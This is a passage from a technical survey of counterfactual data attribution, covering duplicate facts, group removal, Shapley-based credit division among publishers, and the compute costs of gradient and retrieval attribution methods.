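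If so, a citation is weak evidence of which copy supplied an answer. A biography of Marie Curie, its reprint, and a travel guide that mentions her museum would all match her name in the question. But van Dort and Heuss studied one model with one document at a time and did not trace how the model produced its answers, so they cannot say how much the two processes overlap or how the model selects between copies.

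Activation patching is another form of removal when researchers use it to disrupt the internal values at one of two copies in a prompt and check whether the answer changes. If the model can take "Warsaw" from either copy, the answer would stay the same. Researchers would instead need to measure what each copy contributes at intermediate steps, before the model combines them.

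## Removing copies together and dividing credit among them

If deleting one copy of a fact doesn't change the answer because another copy remains, deleting all the copies together tests whether the answer depends on the fact. But this requires finding the copies. In the masking experiment on long documents, the researchers had a list of them, which ordinary users would not have.

### Finding the copies automatically

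Yuan and colleagues built a procedure that finds copies in a long document without such a list. It starts from one passage, such as a chart that a benchmark marks as the source, and has four steps:

1. Extract the fact. A model that reads images and text, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, looks at the passage with the question and answer. It writes the fact as one sentence and lists the exact numbers, names and phrases that express it.
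2. Search. The procedure collects blocks of text from pages that contain one of these strings, and from the ten pages that BM25 ranks highest for the fact.
3. Verify. The model looks at each block and judges whether it states the same claim by itself, with the same entity and value.
4. Mask. The procedure covers the original passage and every block that passed, then asks the question again.

The verification step is needed because a string like "41%" can appear in a report for unrelated reasons. Accepting every block with a matching string would have found 88% of the pages with copies, but only 25% of the accepted pages would have been correct. With verification, 50% of the accepted pages were correct, but the procedure found only 47% of the pages with copies. A reviewer then checked the 28 accepted pages not on the researchers' list and found that ten contained copies. Counting those, 68%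 of the accepted pages were correct and the procedure found 55% of the pages with copies. The procedure fell short of the 70% target the researchers had set in advance, with or without those ten pages.

It did better at changing answers. This table shows how many of the originally correct answers stayed correct under different masks:

| Text masked | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | InternVL3-8B | Qwen3-4B (text only) |
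|---|---|---|---|
| Gold source only | 86% | 77% | 76% |
| Gold source and detected copies | 38% | 35% | 32% |
| Gold source and all listed copies | 24% | 23% | 20% |
| Gold source and every block with a matching string | 21% | 19% | 8% |

These masks cover whole blocks of text, so some of the figures for listed copies are lower than in the earlier experiment, which masked single lines. For Qwen2.5-VL, masking the detected copies lowered survival by 48 percentage points, compared with 62 points for all the listed copies. The automatic procedure therefore closed 78% of the gap between masking one source and masking every listed copy, and the other two models gave almost the same result. With only 25 to 29 answers per model, the 95% intervals for this share run from about 50% to 100% or more. Masking unrelated text of the same area changed survival by less than five points.

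A detector that misses about half of the copies could perform this well because each prompt contained only six pages, so a missed copy elsewhere in the document could not help the model. For 21 of Qwen2.5-VL's 29 answers, the detector found a copy in the prompt. Missed copies would probably matter more if the prompt contained the whole document.

### Groups that are too narrow or too wide

If the group is defined too narrowly, a copy remains after the removal and the model can still give the same answer, as in the earlier experiment that deleted only exact matches from the training data.

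Removing too wide a group of passages also removes other evidence. Suppose the question is "Was Marie Curie born in the capital of Poland?" and the prompt contains the biography and an atlas that gives Warsaw as Poland's capital. Deleting every passage that contains "Warsaw" removes the atlas as well. The model may then fail because the prompt no longer gives the capital, and the test would wrongly attribute the whole loss to removing the birthplace.

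The last row of the table is an example of a wide group. Masking every block with a matching string covered 3.1 times as much area as the verified procedure. Of the blocks it added, 27% contained a known copy, compared with 61% for the verified procedure. On questions whose facts had no known copies, it changed whether the answer was correct in 9.5% of cases, compared with 3.3% for the verified procedure. Fewer answers survived this masking than survived masking all the listed copies, either because it caught copies missing from the list or because it removed other text the model needed.

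Running both versions would give a rough range. An answer that changes when the narrower, verified group is masked probably depends on the fact, while one that stays the same even when the wide group is masked probably does not depend on the fact being in the prompt. For Qwen2.5-VL, 11 answers stayed the same under the verified masks and 6 under the string masks, so about 5 of the 29 would remain uncertain. A closed-book control would help show whether the unchanged answers came from memory.

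### Removing a group from the training data

Removing a fact from the model's parameters would require retraining the model without any of the documents that state it, and doing so separately for each fact. In *GUDA*, Murata, Takida and colleagues (2026) approximate this retraining with machine unlearning, a short period of further training meant to make a model behave as if it had never seen certain data. They tested image generators, not language models, and grouped the training data by object class and artistic style rather than by the fact it states.

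The image generators they used learn to remove noise from pictures. To unlearn a class such as cats, the researchers train the model to turn a noisy picture of a cat into something like the most similar pictures from the other classes. Another part of the loss keeps its predictions for those other classes close to the original model's. The influence of the class on a generated image x is then

L(x; original model) − L(x; unlearned model),

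where L is a lower bound on the log-probability that a model gives the image. This is the group-removal formula with an unlearned model in place of a retrained one.

To check the method, Murata and colleagues also retrained a model from scratch without each of the ten classes in CIFAR-10. For 2,048 generated images, they compared which class each method ranked as most influential:

| Method | Same top class as retraining |
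|---|---|
| GUDA | 72.7% |
| DAS, a gradient method | 71.6% |
| Image similarity | 66.2% |
| GUDA with another unlearning method | 61.9% |
| TRAK | 11.8% |
| Guessing | 10% |

GUDA took about 2 hours, compared with 208 for retraining and 35 for DAS. It was only slightly more accurate than DAS, so its main advantage is speed. The drop to 61.9% with another unlearning method shows how much the result depends on which method is used.

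In a harder test with 16 artistic styles, GUDA agreed with retraining on the top style for 45.6% of images, compared with 33.8% for image similarity. The retrained models in this test started from Stable Diffusion 1.5, so removing a style removed only its fine-tuning images and left anything similar in the original training data. In both tests, GUDA's full ranking of the groups correlated only weakly with the ranking from retraining (0.24 to 0.27). GUDA is therefore more useful for finding the main group than for comparing the rest.

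Applying this to facts in a language model would raise further problems. The groups in these experiments did not overlap, but a biography states many facts and would belong to many groups. Unlearning a group through further training might also hide that the group was incomplete. The model could stop answering "Warsaw" even if the group left out a copy from which a retrained model would have learned the answer.

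### Keeping only one document

Another repair is to remove everything except the document. Its sufficiency can be measured as

v(d alone) − v(no documents).

This gives 1 each for the Curie biography and its reprint, although both have a leave-one-out effect of 0. Without subtracting the result with no documents, even the article on radium would look sufficient if the model could give Curie's birthplace from its training alone.

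This test fails when an answer requires combining documents, a case the leave-one-out test handles. In the earlier film director example, both passages are necessary but neither is sufficient alone, so each scores 0. A high sufficiency score also shows only that the model could have answered from the document, not that the document was necessary or that the model used it.

Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SelfCite*, combine both kinds of test to improve a model's citations. Let r be a statement in the answer, C the full context and E the cited sentences. They define

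- probability drop = log p(r | C) − log p(r | C without E), which measures necessity
- probability hold = log p(r | E) − log p(r | C), which measures sufficiency.

Adding them cancels the full context, which leaves a reward of log p(r | E) − log p(r | C without E).

Suppose the prompt contains the biography, the reprint and the radium article. The model gives "Warsaw" a probability of 0.9 if it has at least one of the first two texts, and 0.1 otherwise. The scores for three possible citations are:

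| Cited text | Drop | Hold | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biography | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Biography and reprint | 2.20 | 0 | 2.20 |
| Radium article | 0 | −2.20 | −2.20 |

The biography and the radium article have the same drop but different holds. The reprint still affects the biography's reward, which would be 2.20 without the reprint in the prompt. Citing both copies gets the highest reward. This identifies the group that the answer depends on, but a reader who only wants to check the claim doesn't need the second citation. Chuang and colleagues limit such excess by rejecting most citations longer than 384 tokens.

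They started with LongCite-8B, a model that other researchers had trained to cite individual sentences. For each statement, they sampled ten possible citations and kept the one with the highest reward. This raised the citation score on LongBench-Cite, a set of five long-context datasets, from 73.8 to 77.5 out of 100. Training the model to prefer the selected citations gave 77.9 without the extra sampling, and using both methods gave 79.1.

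On HotpotQA, selecting citations by either part of the reward raised the citation score from 64.1, to 66.6 for probability drop and 67.0 for hold. Selecting by their sum raised it to 68.8. GPT-4o assigns this score by judging whether the cited sentences support the statement, so the results show that the reward selects better supporting evidence. They are only indirect evidence that the new citations are more faithful.

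### Shapley values

Group removal gives one number for the whole group, but a company that pays publishers has to divide it. The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, is a document's average added effect over all orders in which the documents could be added. For the biography and its reprint there are two orders:

| Order | Biography adds | Reprint adds |
|---|---|---|
| Biography, then reprint | 1 | 0 |
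| Reprint, then biography | 0 | 1 |
| Average | ½ | ½ |

With n documents, the Shapley value of document d is the sum, over every set S of the other documents, of

|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! × [v(S with d) − v(S)],

where |S| is the number of documents in S. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the documents in S come before d. In the two-copy case it is ½ both for the empty set and for the set containing the other copy, so the biography's value is ½ × (1 − 0) + ½ × (1 − 1) = ½.

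The Shapley value is the only rule that meets four conditions:

- The values add up to v(D) − v(no documents).
- Documents with the same effect in every set get the same value.
- A document that never changes the outcome gets zero.
- If v is the sum of two outcomes, each document's value is the sum of its values for the two.

The Shapley value gives each of n interchangeable copies 1/n, the same as its degree of responsibility. With three or more copies, this is larger than a copy's effect in random halves, because most random halves contain another copy, while the Shapley value gives every set size, including zero, the same total weight.

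A Shapley value does not measure whether a document was necessary. The two film passages get ½ each, as the biography and the reprint do, but deleting either film passage would lose the answer, while deleting only the biography or only the reprint would change nothing. A Shapley value also does not show how much the answer depends on a fact. If the prompt also contains a reprint of the passage with the director's birthplace, the passage naming the director gets ⅔ and the two birthplace passages get ⅙ each. The birthplace's total share falls from ½ to ⅓, although the answer depends on it as much as before.

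### Comparing the scores on retrieved documents

In *Source Attribution in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Nematov, Kalai and colleagues (2025) tested whether such scores identify the documents that matter together. They used 100 questions from a biomedical dataset and 100 from Natural Questions, with ten documents per question, five of them relevant. The outcome v was the log-probability of the model's original answer. For each question, they removed each pair of documents in turn to find which pair's removal lowered v the most, then did the same for groups of three, four and five.

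This table shows the average share of each method's top two documents that belonged to the best pair on Natural Questions:

| Method | Qwen 3B | Mistral 7B | Llama 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact Shapley value | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| ContextCite | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| TMC-Shapley | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Beta Shapley | 0.58 | 0.66 | 0.59 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.62 |

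Guessing would score 0.2. The middle four methods used 64 samples. Like ContextCite, Kernel SHAP fits a linear equation, but it gives more weight to very small and very large subsets. TMC-Shapley averages over a sample of orders, and Beta Shapley samples subsets of different sizes.

Kernel SHAP and ContextCite did about as well as the exact Shapley value, and leave-one-out did much worse. The gap was also large for groups of five, where leave-one-out scored 0.59 to 0.61 and the exact Shapley value scored 0.74 to 0.78. Guessing would score 0.5 on average. Frequent repetition among relevant documents could explain the gap, but Nematov and colleagues did not measure the overlap in these datasets.

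They then wrote 20 questions for each of three relationships between documents, using invented facts so that the models could not answer from memory. They examined the scores for these questions but did not calculate each method's accuracy.

**Redundancy.** Two near-duplicates each contained the answer, and in both orders the one placed first got the higher score. The researchers call this position bias, but the wording of the answers may explain part of it. In their example, which asked about a traditional greeting, the model wrote "touching elbows" when the document with those words came first, and "elbow-touch greeting" when the other did. Because v is the probability of the exact answer, the document that supplied the wording should score higher, even if both state the fact equally well.

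In the complementarity case, each of two documents gave half of the answer. All the methods ranked both highly, matching the exhaustive search. But the scores looked much like those for duplicates, with one document slightly ahead of the other, so a user could not use them to tell complementary documents from duplicates. The earlier formula that compares joint and single removals would usually distinguish them.

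**Synergy.** The model needed one document to identify a person or place and another for the answer. All the methods gave most of the credit to the document with the answer, whichever document came first. The researchers consider this a failure, but it may be a fair result for the outcome they measured. One question was about the salary of a planet's most popular actor. One document named the actor, while the other gave her name and salary and described her as one of the highest earners. A model with only the second document could probably guess most of the answer, so that document should have a higher Shapley value.

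### Valuing the best source for each point

Exact Shapley values need the outcome for every possible set of documents. Patel, Zhou and Fanti (2025), in *MAXSHAPLEY*, avoid this with a simpler definition of value. A language model splits the answer into key points and scores how well each source supports each point. The value of a set I of sources is

U(I) = the sum over key points j of wⱼ × (the highest vᵢⱼ among the sources i in I),

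where vᵢⱼ is source i's support for point j and wⱼ is the weight of that point. Only the best source for each point counts, so a second source that is no better adds nothing to the value of the set. It can still receive part of the credit.

Suppose the answer is that Curie was born in Warsaw in 1867, and the place and year each have a weight of ½. The biography scores 0.9 on both points. The history of physics scores 0.6 on the place and 0 on the year. For the place, the two sources share the first 0.6 equally and the biography gets the remaining 0.3, so the biography gets 0.6 in total and the history gets 0.3. For the year, the biography gets all 0.9. After weighting, the biography's credit is 0.75 and the history's is 0.15. For any number of sources, the same procedure divides each level of support equally among the sources that reach it, and the result is the exact Shapley value for this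 definition of U.

Patel and colleagues tested the method on 295 questions from three datasets, with six sources per question. On MuSiQue, whose questions need facts from two sources, they compared the method's top-ranked sources with those human annotators marked as relevant. The overlap, measured as the number of shared sources divided by the number in at least one set, was 0.88. The method used 5.4% as many tokens as calculating exact Shapley values from regenerated answers. Its rankings agreed strongly with the exact Shapley rankings on MuSiQue and HotpotQA, and moderately on MS MARCO, a set of web search questions.

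The exact values were an unreliable standard because they depended on a language model's scores for whole answers. In one case, two answers with the same meaning received average scores of 0.3 and 1.0. Scoring support for individual points avoids this problem.

But MaxShapley measures how well each document supports the answer, without removing documents or rerunning the model that wrote it. It would therefore give the biography the same credit even if the model had answered from memory. This may be acceptable for paying publishers, but the scores do not measure how much the answer depended on each document. The formula also gives no extra value to sources that support a point only in combination. It would divide credit sensibly between the two film passages only if the answer's key points listed the director's name and birthplace separately.

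### Adding copies to get more credit

Dividing credit equally among copies gives publishers a reason to make more of them. Suppose publishers A and B each have one page that gives Curie's birthplace, and either page is enough for the answer. Each publisher gets ½ of the credit. If A publishes a second copy and the search system retrieves all three pages, each page gets ⅓, so A gets ⅔ and B gets ⅓, even though the answer is the same and B's page is as useful as before. With k copies, A gets k/(k + 1). If the search system returns a fixed number of pages, A's copies could also push B's page out of the prompt.

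Copying does not always increase a publisher's credit. In the film example, a publisher that owned only the birthplace passage would reduce its share from ½ to ⅓ by adding a copy. The incentive to copy is strongest when several publishers have the same information, which is common for well-known facts.

Rewarding agreement between sources makes the problem worse. Patel and colleagues describe a version of their method in which t sources for the same point are together worth 1 + λ(t − 1) instead of 1, with λ between 0 and 1. With λ = ½, A and B each start with 0.75. After A adds a copy, the three pages are worth 2 in total, so A gets 1.33 and B 0.67. The researchers warn that repeated support can be misleading when sources are copies or minor rewrites, and suggest removing duplicates, grouping similar sources or capping the reward. A cap limits the total reward, but A still gets two thirds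 of it.

No rule can prevent this if it treats identical pages equally and distributes the full value of 1, because those two requirements alone force each of the three pages to get ⅓. A rule that resists copying must therefore distribute less than the full value, treat identical pages differently or take account of who owns them.

### Rules that resist copying

One option is to pay each page according to its effect in random halves, known in game theory as the Banzhaf value. This table compares it with the Shapley value when B has one page:

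| A's pages | Shapley: A | Shapley: B | Random halves: A | Random halves: B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.375 | 0.125 |
| 9 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.018 | 0.002 |

With random halves, A gains nothing from a second copy and loses from a third. But the payments no longer add up to the value of the answer. They total 0.75 with three pages and 0.02 with ten. By adding a second copy, A can also halve B's payment without lowering its own, which a competitor might want to do. Scaling the payments to total 1 would restore the original problem, because A would again get two thirds.

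Leave-one-out payments, which give both publishers nothing, are an extreme version of this option.

Treating each publisher as a single participant works better in this example. The calculation adds or removes all of A's pages together, so A and B get ½ each however many pages A has. This method requires reliable ownership records, because A could otherwise register a second publisher and claim another share. It also requires a separate rule for dividing a publisher's payment among its own authors.

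Removing duplicates before valuing the pages also stops A from gaining, but someone has to decide which page to keep. If the system keeps A's page, B gets nothing for identical text. It could keep the oldest page if publication dates are reliable, or divide the payment equally among the owners of all the copies.

This approach also depends on accurate matching. A could paraphrase its page to evade a search for repeated wording, and the search could wrongly merge pages that share a template but state different facts. Removing a correctly matched page may still discard useful information, such as Curie's year of birth if the system keeps the history of physics instead of the biography. If several independent sources confirm a disputed claim, removing all but one discards evidence that may have influenced the answer. The values would then apply to a shorter prompt than the one the model used.

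In *Fair Document Valuation in LLM Summaries via Shapley Values*, Ye and Yoganarasimhan (2026) group similar documents but keep all of them. Their method, Cluster Shapley, represents each document's meaning as a list of numbers and puts documents with similar numbers in a cluster. It calculates Shapley values for the clusters, then divides each cluster's value equally among its documents. A setting controls how similar documents must be to share a cluster. Smaller clusters give more accurate values but take more computation.

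The method is meant to save computation, and it only partly prevents owners from gaining credit by copying their pages. If A's two pages form one cluster and B's differently worded page forms another, each cluster gets ½ and A gains nothing. But if all three pages are in one cluster, the equal division gives A ⅔ again. Dividing the cluster's value among owners instead of documents would fix this, but would again require ownership records.

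Ye and Yoganarasimhan tested the method on summaries of Amazon reviews for 24 products, with two questions per product and eight reviews per question. It reached a given accuracy with fewer evaluations than general methods for approximating Shapley values. They also tested two simpler payment rules. Equal payments differed from the exact Shapley values by more than 150% on average, and payments proportional to relevance differed by more than 30%. Percentage errors can become very large when a review's true value is close to zero, which may explain part of the 150%. Paying by relevance also rewards every copy in full, because each document is scored separately.

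None of these calculations can distinguish an original from a plagiarized copy. If another site copies the only page that states a fact, and the search system retrieves both, each site gets a Shapley value of ½. The two texts have the same effect on the model, so deciding which publisher deserves the credit requires evidence of who wrote the text first.

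## What counterfactual attribution costs to compute

Group removals and Shapley values require many more tests than single removals. For training data, even single removals take far too much computation to be practical, so researchers use approximations that are less accurate but run faster and need less storage.

### The cost of retraining

Suppose a training run takes 10²⁵ arithmetic operations and the training set contains a billion documents. Retraining the model without each document in turn takes a billion runs, or 10³⁴ operations. There are about 5 × 10¹⁷ pairs of documents, so testing every pair takes about 5 × 10⁴² operations. A cluster that performs 10²¹ operations per second would finish one run in less than three hours, but it would need about 320,000 years to test every document and about 160 trillion years to test every pair.

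These totals assume one run per test. In the earlier example of a noisy effect, measuring one document's influence took about 200 pairs of runs. The runs on the full data could be reused for every document, but each document would still need 200 runs without it, which would raise the total for single removals to 2 × 10³⁶.

The assumed run size is realistic, though low for some current models. Epoch AI estimates that training Llama-3 70B took just under 10²⁵ operations. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 used no more than 10²⁶. A LessWrong post, *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), says this figure includes the reinforcement learning that follows the first stage of training. At 10²⁶ operations per run, all the totals above would be ten times larger.

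Training on random subsets takes less compute because each run provides information about many documents. For their datamodels, Ilyas and colleagues trained 300,000 image classifiers on random halves of CIFAR-10. Each took 17 seconds on an A100, an Nvidia data-centre graphics processor (GPU). A machine with eight A100s could train 40,000 a day and finish the set in about a week. The researchers also trained 1.5 million classifiers on 10% subsets.

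The same design would take a very large amount of compute for a large language model. If training on half of the data takes 5 × 10²⁴ operations, 300,000 runs take 1.5 × 10³⁰, as many as 150,000 training runs on the full data. Retraining the model once for each of a billion documents, with that document removed, would take over 6,000 times as many operations. However, a billion documents would probably need more than the 300,000 runs used for the 50,000 images in CIFAR-10.

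Exact Shapley values are even less feasible to compute. They require a training run for every subset of the data (Quirke, Jaburi et al., 2026, *Bergson*), and a set of only 30 documents has more than a billion subsets.

### A gradient for every document

Gradient methods require only one trained model. Computing a document's gradient takes roughly as much computation as training on it once, so computing gradients for the whole training set takes about as much as one training pass. If training used each document once, the total is about 10²⁵ operations instead of 10³⁴.

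Storage is then the main difficulty. A gradient contains one number per parameter, so at two bytes per number, one gradient of a model with 8 billion parameters takes up 16 GB. A billion gradients take up 16 exabytes, or 16 million terabytes.

Recomputing the gradients for each new set of questions avoids storing them but takes too long. *What is Your Data Worth to GPT?* (Choe, Ahn et al., 2024) estimates that comparing 256 texts with a billion tokens of training data, using EK-FAC and Llama 3 8B, would take 11,300 hours on an A100. At the paper's price of $4 an hour, that would cost about $45,000.

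Random projection shortens each gradient before storage. At 4,096 numbers per document, the shortened gradients for a billion documents take up only about 8 TB. But a single matrix that turns 8 billion numbers into 4,096 would take up about 128 TB.

Choe and colleagues' method, LoGra, avoids building this matrix. It shortens a layer's list of inputs and its list of output gradients separately and then multiplies them, instead of projecting the finished gradient. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, shortening each list to 64 numbers gives a 64 × 64 gradient, which has 4,096 entries instead of 16.8 million. The projection matrices for the whole model take up about 1 GB.

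At the speeds Choe and colleagues measured, an A100 would need about 59 hours to compute and store LoGra's gradients for a billion tokens. Comparing them with the 256 texts would take less than two more hours. The stored gradients took up 3.5 TB because LoGra keeps a separate projection for each layer. At that rate, a billion documents of about 440 tokens each would need 1,500 TB, so the estimate of 8 TB is optimistic.

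### How much accuracy compression loses

LoRIF, the method of Li and colleagues, compresses the projected gradients further by approximating each one as the product of a column and a row of numbers. Storing a 64 × 64 gradient then takes 128 numbers instead of 4,096. LoRIF also keeps only the main directions of the curvature matrix, because the full matrix is too large for memory when the projections are long.

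Li and colleagues compared the methods on a small GPT-2 model with about 233,000 training sequences. The last column gives the linear datamodeling score:

| Method | Storage | Time to score 487 texts | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC | 2 GiB | 20 hours | 0.39 |
| LoGra, long projections | 575 GiB | 211 seconds | 0.31 |
| LoRIF, high storage | 511 GiB | 287 seconds | 0.34 |
| LoGra, medium projections | 144 GiB | 56 seconds | 0.21 |
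| LoRIF, medium storage | 17 GiB | 26 seconds | 0.21 |
| LoGra, short projections | 36 GiB | 16 seconds | 0.14 |
| LoRIF, low storage | 4 GiB | 3 seconds | 0.14 |

LoGra lost more than half its accuracy when its storage fell by a factor of 16. LoRIF matched the two smaller versions of LoGra with about a ninth of the storage, even though the one column and one row it stored captured only 30–38% of a typical gradient's squared size. LoRIF used the saved space for longer projections, which made up for the loss. For Apertus, a 70-billion-parameter model, the column and row captured 55–74%.

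The researchers also compared the scores with the measured effects of removing single examples. On a GPT-2 task with 1,024 training examples, they removed 50 examples one at a time and retrained the model without each, using 50 random seeds. The rank correlation between the estimated and measured effects was 0.40 for LoRIF and 0.36 for LoGra, so both are only rough guides to how necessary a document is, even in a small training set.

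Estimates can be much more accurate if one can repeat the training. Quirke and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 and checked four methods from their open-source library, Bergson, against 400 retrained models. MAGIC had a linear datamodeling score of 0.98, compared with 0.39 for SOURCE, 0.26 for EK-FAC and 0.18 for TrackStar. They recommend that users choose the method closest to MAGIC that their compute allows. But MAGIC needs the model's intermediate states from training, so outsiders cannot apply it to a model's original training if the developer released only the final parameters.

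### Shortlists and distilled encoders

Another way to reduce computation is to run a faster search first and compute gradients only for the documents it selects. Choosing 10,000 candidates from a billion documents reduces the gradient computation by a factor of 100,000. However, the search may discard influential documents that share few words with the question.

Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, give some evidence of how large this loss might be. They used TrackStar to search all 365 million passages in the training data of an 8-billion-parameter model, without a shortlist. For each of 5,415 facts, they took the ten passages ranked highest by TrackStar and the ten ranked highest by BM25, trained the model for one more step on each passage, and measured the change in the probability of the fact. TrackStar's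 passages raised the probability by 2.11% on average, and BM25's by 0.83%. But BM25's top ten included a passage that stated the fact for 85% of the facts, compared with 52% for TrackStar's.

A shortlist based on shared words is therefore useful for finding copies of a fact but may miss much of what influenced the answer. Tests on small sets of candidates can also overstate how well a method works. Chang and colleagues found that TRAK scored 0.40 when given 300 distractors per question, but 0.001 when it had to search 19.6 million sentences. A score of 1 means that a correct sentence always ranked first.

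A distilled encoder is a small model trained to predict the results of a gradient method. Kachler, Sileo and Denis (2026), in *Influcoder*, trained an encoder with 68 million parameters to predict how similar two texts' gradients would be in Qwen3-4B. The encoder was 35 times as fast as LoGra on the same model. The smallest encoder represents a text with 512 numbers, so a billion texts would take about 1 TB at two bytes per number.

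Influcoder lost little accuracy on the kinds of data its encoder was trained on. On DATE-LM's test with altered facts, it ranked 46% of the correct documents in its top 50, compared with 50% for LESS, the gradient method closest to it in design. Influcoder took about 8 minutes, including training, while LESS took 43. But Kachler and colleagues report that accuracy drops significantly on other kinds of data. The encoder also learns to predict gradient similarity, not the results of retraining, so it reproduces the gradient method's errors.

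### The largest systems so far

The largest demonstrations differ in whether they used a large model or a large amount of text:

| System | Model size | Text processed | Resources |
|---|---|---|---|
| TrackStar | 8 billion | 160 billion tokens | 87 TB of storage |
| LoGra | 8 billion | 1 billion tokens | One A100 for about 59 hours; 3.5 TB |
| LoRIF | 70 billion | 3.8 million fine-tuning examples | Two H200s for 186–200 hours; 0.36–1.43 TB |
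| Bergson | 12 billion | 10 million tokens | Up to 16 A100s |
| dattri-LLM | 110 billion | 512 sequences of 512 tokens | Four H200s for about 90 seconds |

Only the TrackStar experiment covered all the text a model had learned from, and that training set was small by current standards. At TrackStar's rate of storage per token, an index of the 4 trillion tokens in OLMo 2 1B's first stage of training would take about 2.2 petabytes.

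LoRIF's index covers only fine-tuning data, but once Li and colleagues had built it for the 70-billion-parameter model, they could use it to score 1,000 new answers in 4 to 14 minutes, depending on the length of the projections.

The last row comes from *dattri-LLM* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), whose library processed text 3.2 times as fast, on average, as the fastest competing library. The test shows that gradient methods can run on a very large model, but it used very little text. With EK-FAC, the library processed 5.6 sequences per second on a 110-billion-parameter model. At that speed, the four H200s, which are newer Nvidia GPUs, would take more than five years to process a billion sequences.

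Quirke and colleagues also applied MAGIC, which is more accurate, to a 7-billion-parameter model by training only a small set of added parameters on 130 million tokens. They used it to find the tokens that most improved the model's answers to biosecurity questions. Retraining without the top 10% of tokens raised the loss on those questions by 0.062, compared with 0.003 when they removed a random 10%. This is good evidence that MAGIC can find influential text in fine-tuning data, though nobody has used it on the full training of a model this large.

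### Running the prompt again

Testing retrieved documents takes much less computation than testing training documents. A prompt with 20 documents has 20 single removals, 190 pairs and 1,048,576 subsets. Processing a token takes about two operations per parameter, so a model with 8 billion parameters needs 1.6 × 10¹⁴ operations to process a full prompt of 10,000 tokens. Subsets contain half the documents on average, so running all of them takes about 8 × 10¹⁹ operations, less than a hundred-thousandth of the assumed training run. That would be feasible for an experiment, but not for every user question.

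Sampling avoids most of these runs. To estimate Shapley values, Randl and colleagues use at most ten prompts per document, or 200 for 20 documents. Five documents have only 32 subsets, so they run them all. For larger sets, they sample subsets in complementary pairs. With 20 documents, for example, if one prompt contains documents 1 to 8, its partner contains documents 9 to 20. They then fit the scores to several samples of the results and average the fitted scores, which improves the estimates without running the model again.

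*AttriBoT* speeds up single removals in three ways. The first is caching. A language model's internal values for a token depend only on the text before it, so deleting document 15 leaves the values for documents 1 to 14 unchanged. With 20 documents of equal length, removing each one in turn normally means processing 380 documents in total. Reusing the stored values reduces this to 190.

It also tests large parts of the context before small ones. If each of 20 documents has 30 sentences, testing every sentence takes 600 removals, while testing the documents first and then only the sentences in the top two takes 80. A smaller proxy model can also replace the model that wrote the answer. If the proxy has a tenth of the parameters, each run takes about a tenth of the compute, but the proxy may depend on different documents because it stores fewer facts. Together, these techniques can make the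 test more than 300 times faster.

A method that discards low-scoring documents at the first step can also make the problem with copies worse. If two documents state the same fact and both score near zero, the method will never examine the sentences that state it.

### How copies change the number of tests

If nobody knows which documents are copies, group removal can require trying many combinations. When five of the 20 documents state the fact, testing every group of up to five takes 21,699 runs.

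A procedure with fewer model runs can find one such group. It starts with an empty prompt and adds the documents one at a time, keeping each one only if the model still can't answer. With five interchangeable copies and 15 irrelevant documents, it keeps all the irrelevant documents and excludes only the five copies. This takes 21 runs, including one with the empty prompt.

This works if the model cannot answer from memory and extra documents never make its answer worse. When several groups would change the answer, the result depends on the order. In the earlier film example with a reprint, the procedure could return either the passage naming the director or both copies of the birthplace passage.

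Clustering the copies first reduces the number of units to test. If the 20 documents form eight clusters, there are only eight single removals, 28 pairs and 256 subsets. Comparing texts takes little compute compared with running a large model, but a copy placed in the wrong cluster can still hide the effect of removing a document. Overlap between documents also affects sampling methods, so Randl and colleagues leave out a step of Kernel SHAP that assumes the documents are independent.

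Knowing which documents to remove together matters even more for training data. A billion documents contain about 1.7 × 10²⁶ groups of three, but testing one known group takes a single extra training run, plus any repeats to average out noise. Random subsets are a poor way to test large groups because they rarely lack every copy. With 18 copies, only about one in 300,000 random halves of the data would lack them all. Including or excluding the copies as a unit would leave them all out of half of the runs. But a different question may require different groups and new training runs.

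### Removable modules and fast text search

Developers could reduce the compute needed for some removals by building models from separable parts. FlexOlmo, a design from AI2, lets each data owner train a separate module, called an expert, alongside a fixed, shared public model. AI2 can combine the experts without training them together and can leave one out when the model answers a question. Removing an owner's data then means rerunning a prompt instead of retraining the model.

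Removing an owner's expert tests the influence of that owner's whole collection rather than a single document. Copies can still hide this influence, because the public model or another owner's expert may have learned the same fact. But testing combinations of owners is practical. With 20 owners, removing each owner alone and then each pair takes 210 reruns of the prompt.

OLMoTrace, also from AI2, instead searches trillions of tokens of training data for long passages that match an answer word for word. It returns results in seconds because it looks up the text in an index and computes no gradients. It can find duplicates but not restatements. This makes it a useful first step in finding the copies to remove as a group, but it cannot replace the removal.

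### Who can check the results

If only a few companies can afford to compute attributions, publishers paid based on them need a way to check them. Repeating the usual evaluation takes a lot of computation even for small models. For the GPT-2 comparison, Li and colleagues trained 500 models, five on each of 100 random subsets.

*Efficiently Verifiable Proofs of Data Attribution* (2025) proposes a way to check attributions with less computation. A company with plenty of computing power calculates the attributions, and an outsider tests them by exchanging messages with the company and doing some training runs. The number of runs depends on how accurate the attributions must be, not on how many documents there are. A dishonest company would be unlikely to get inaccurate attributions accepted, even if it had unlimited computing power.

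The outsider still needs the training data, the code and enough money for several runs. At 10²⁵ operations per run, few publishers could pay for even one. The guarantee also concerns average error over random subsets of the training data. Few of those subsets lack every copy of a fact, so a company's estimate of the effect of removing all the copies could be badly wrong without raising the average error much.

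Claims about retrieved documents are much easier to check. Anyone with access to the model and the full prompt can delete the documents and run the model again. But users of commercial search products often see only the cited passages, so they couldn't repeat the test unless the company disclosed the rest of the prompt.

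## Whether an output that survives every single removal has a source

Building a model from separable parts also makes it feasible to remove every item in a training set, one at a time. In *Outputs of generative diffusion models are often unattributable*, Dai and Gifford (2026) did this with image generators and found that removing a single item changed the images less as the training set grew. They conclude that it is practically impossible to attribute the output of current image generators to a particular picture, person or artist. Whether this conclusion follows depends on how one treats copies.

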